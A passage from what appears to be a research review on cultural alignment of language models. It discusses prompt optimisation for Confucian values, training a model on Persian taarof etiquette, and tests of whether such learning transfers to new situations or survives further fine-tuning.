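Fewer failures would matter to users, but a score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty doesn't separate respect for a culture from understanding of its concepts. A kind, accurate reply about the tea ceremony can meet all three criteria even if the model couldn't distinguish a good tea bowl from a bad one. An average of 50 examples per area also leaves little room for the contrasting cases needed for a single concept.

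PICACO, which represents Confucian virtues with four general values, changes only the instruction that precedes a user's question. Jiang and colleagues start with a simple instruction and improve it in up to ten rounds. In each round, the model answers 50 questions, GPT-4o mini scores the replies, and PICACO keeps the best ones. It then generates new instructions and chooses the one that makes such replies most likely.

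The researchers test the final instruction on 800 questions that weren't among the 50 used to develop it. This is a reasonable test of transfer to new questions, although both sets come from the same ten collections. Because the model's parameters don't change, success depends mostly on abilities it already had. Success also requires the instruction to be present, so the model is still applying the values on request.

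### Carrying over to new conduct

In all of these studies, the test resembles the intervention. The dilemmas used for steering and testing come from the same ten survey questions, and the taarof model plays the same kind of role in training and testing. None of the reported results shows that the change affects the advice the model gives when nobody has mentioned a culture's norms.

Researchers could use the example of the traveller in Tehran to test this. The taarof model learned to speak as the passenger, but the traveller is asking an assistant how to say "thank you" in Persian. To warn her that the driver expects to be paid, the model would have to recognise taarof between two other people and decide that she needs to know about it. If training on role-play alone produced this warning, even when she wanted a one-line answer, the change would be hard to explain as a rule for writing polite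 refusals.

Transfer to related concepts is harder to interpret. People in China also turn down gifts at first, so a model trained on taarof might handle Chinese gifts better. That could mean it had learned something about ritual offers, or only that it now refused more gifts. Better results on dilemmas wouldn't settle the question either, since Lee and colleagues found that training on Korean dilemmas did not improve answers to Chinese ones, although both cultures have a Confucian heritage. The most informative test would use related concepts that require different behaviour. For example, a model trained on taarof should become better at recognising indirect Japanese refusals without filling its replies with Persian compliments.

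Researchers should also check whether a change survives further training. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma on two ordinary tests of language understanding, changing only about 10% of its parameters. Its cultural scores fell when they changed the parts with the most culture neurons, but hardly moved when they changed parts without such neurons. A developer who had taught a model taarof could therefore accidentally weaken what it had learned while teaching it something unrelated.
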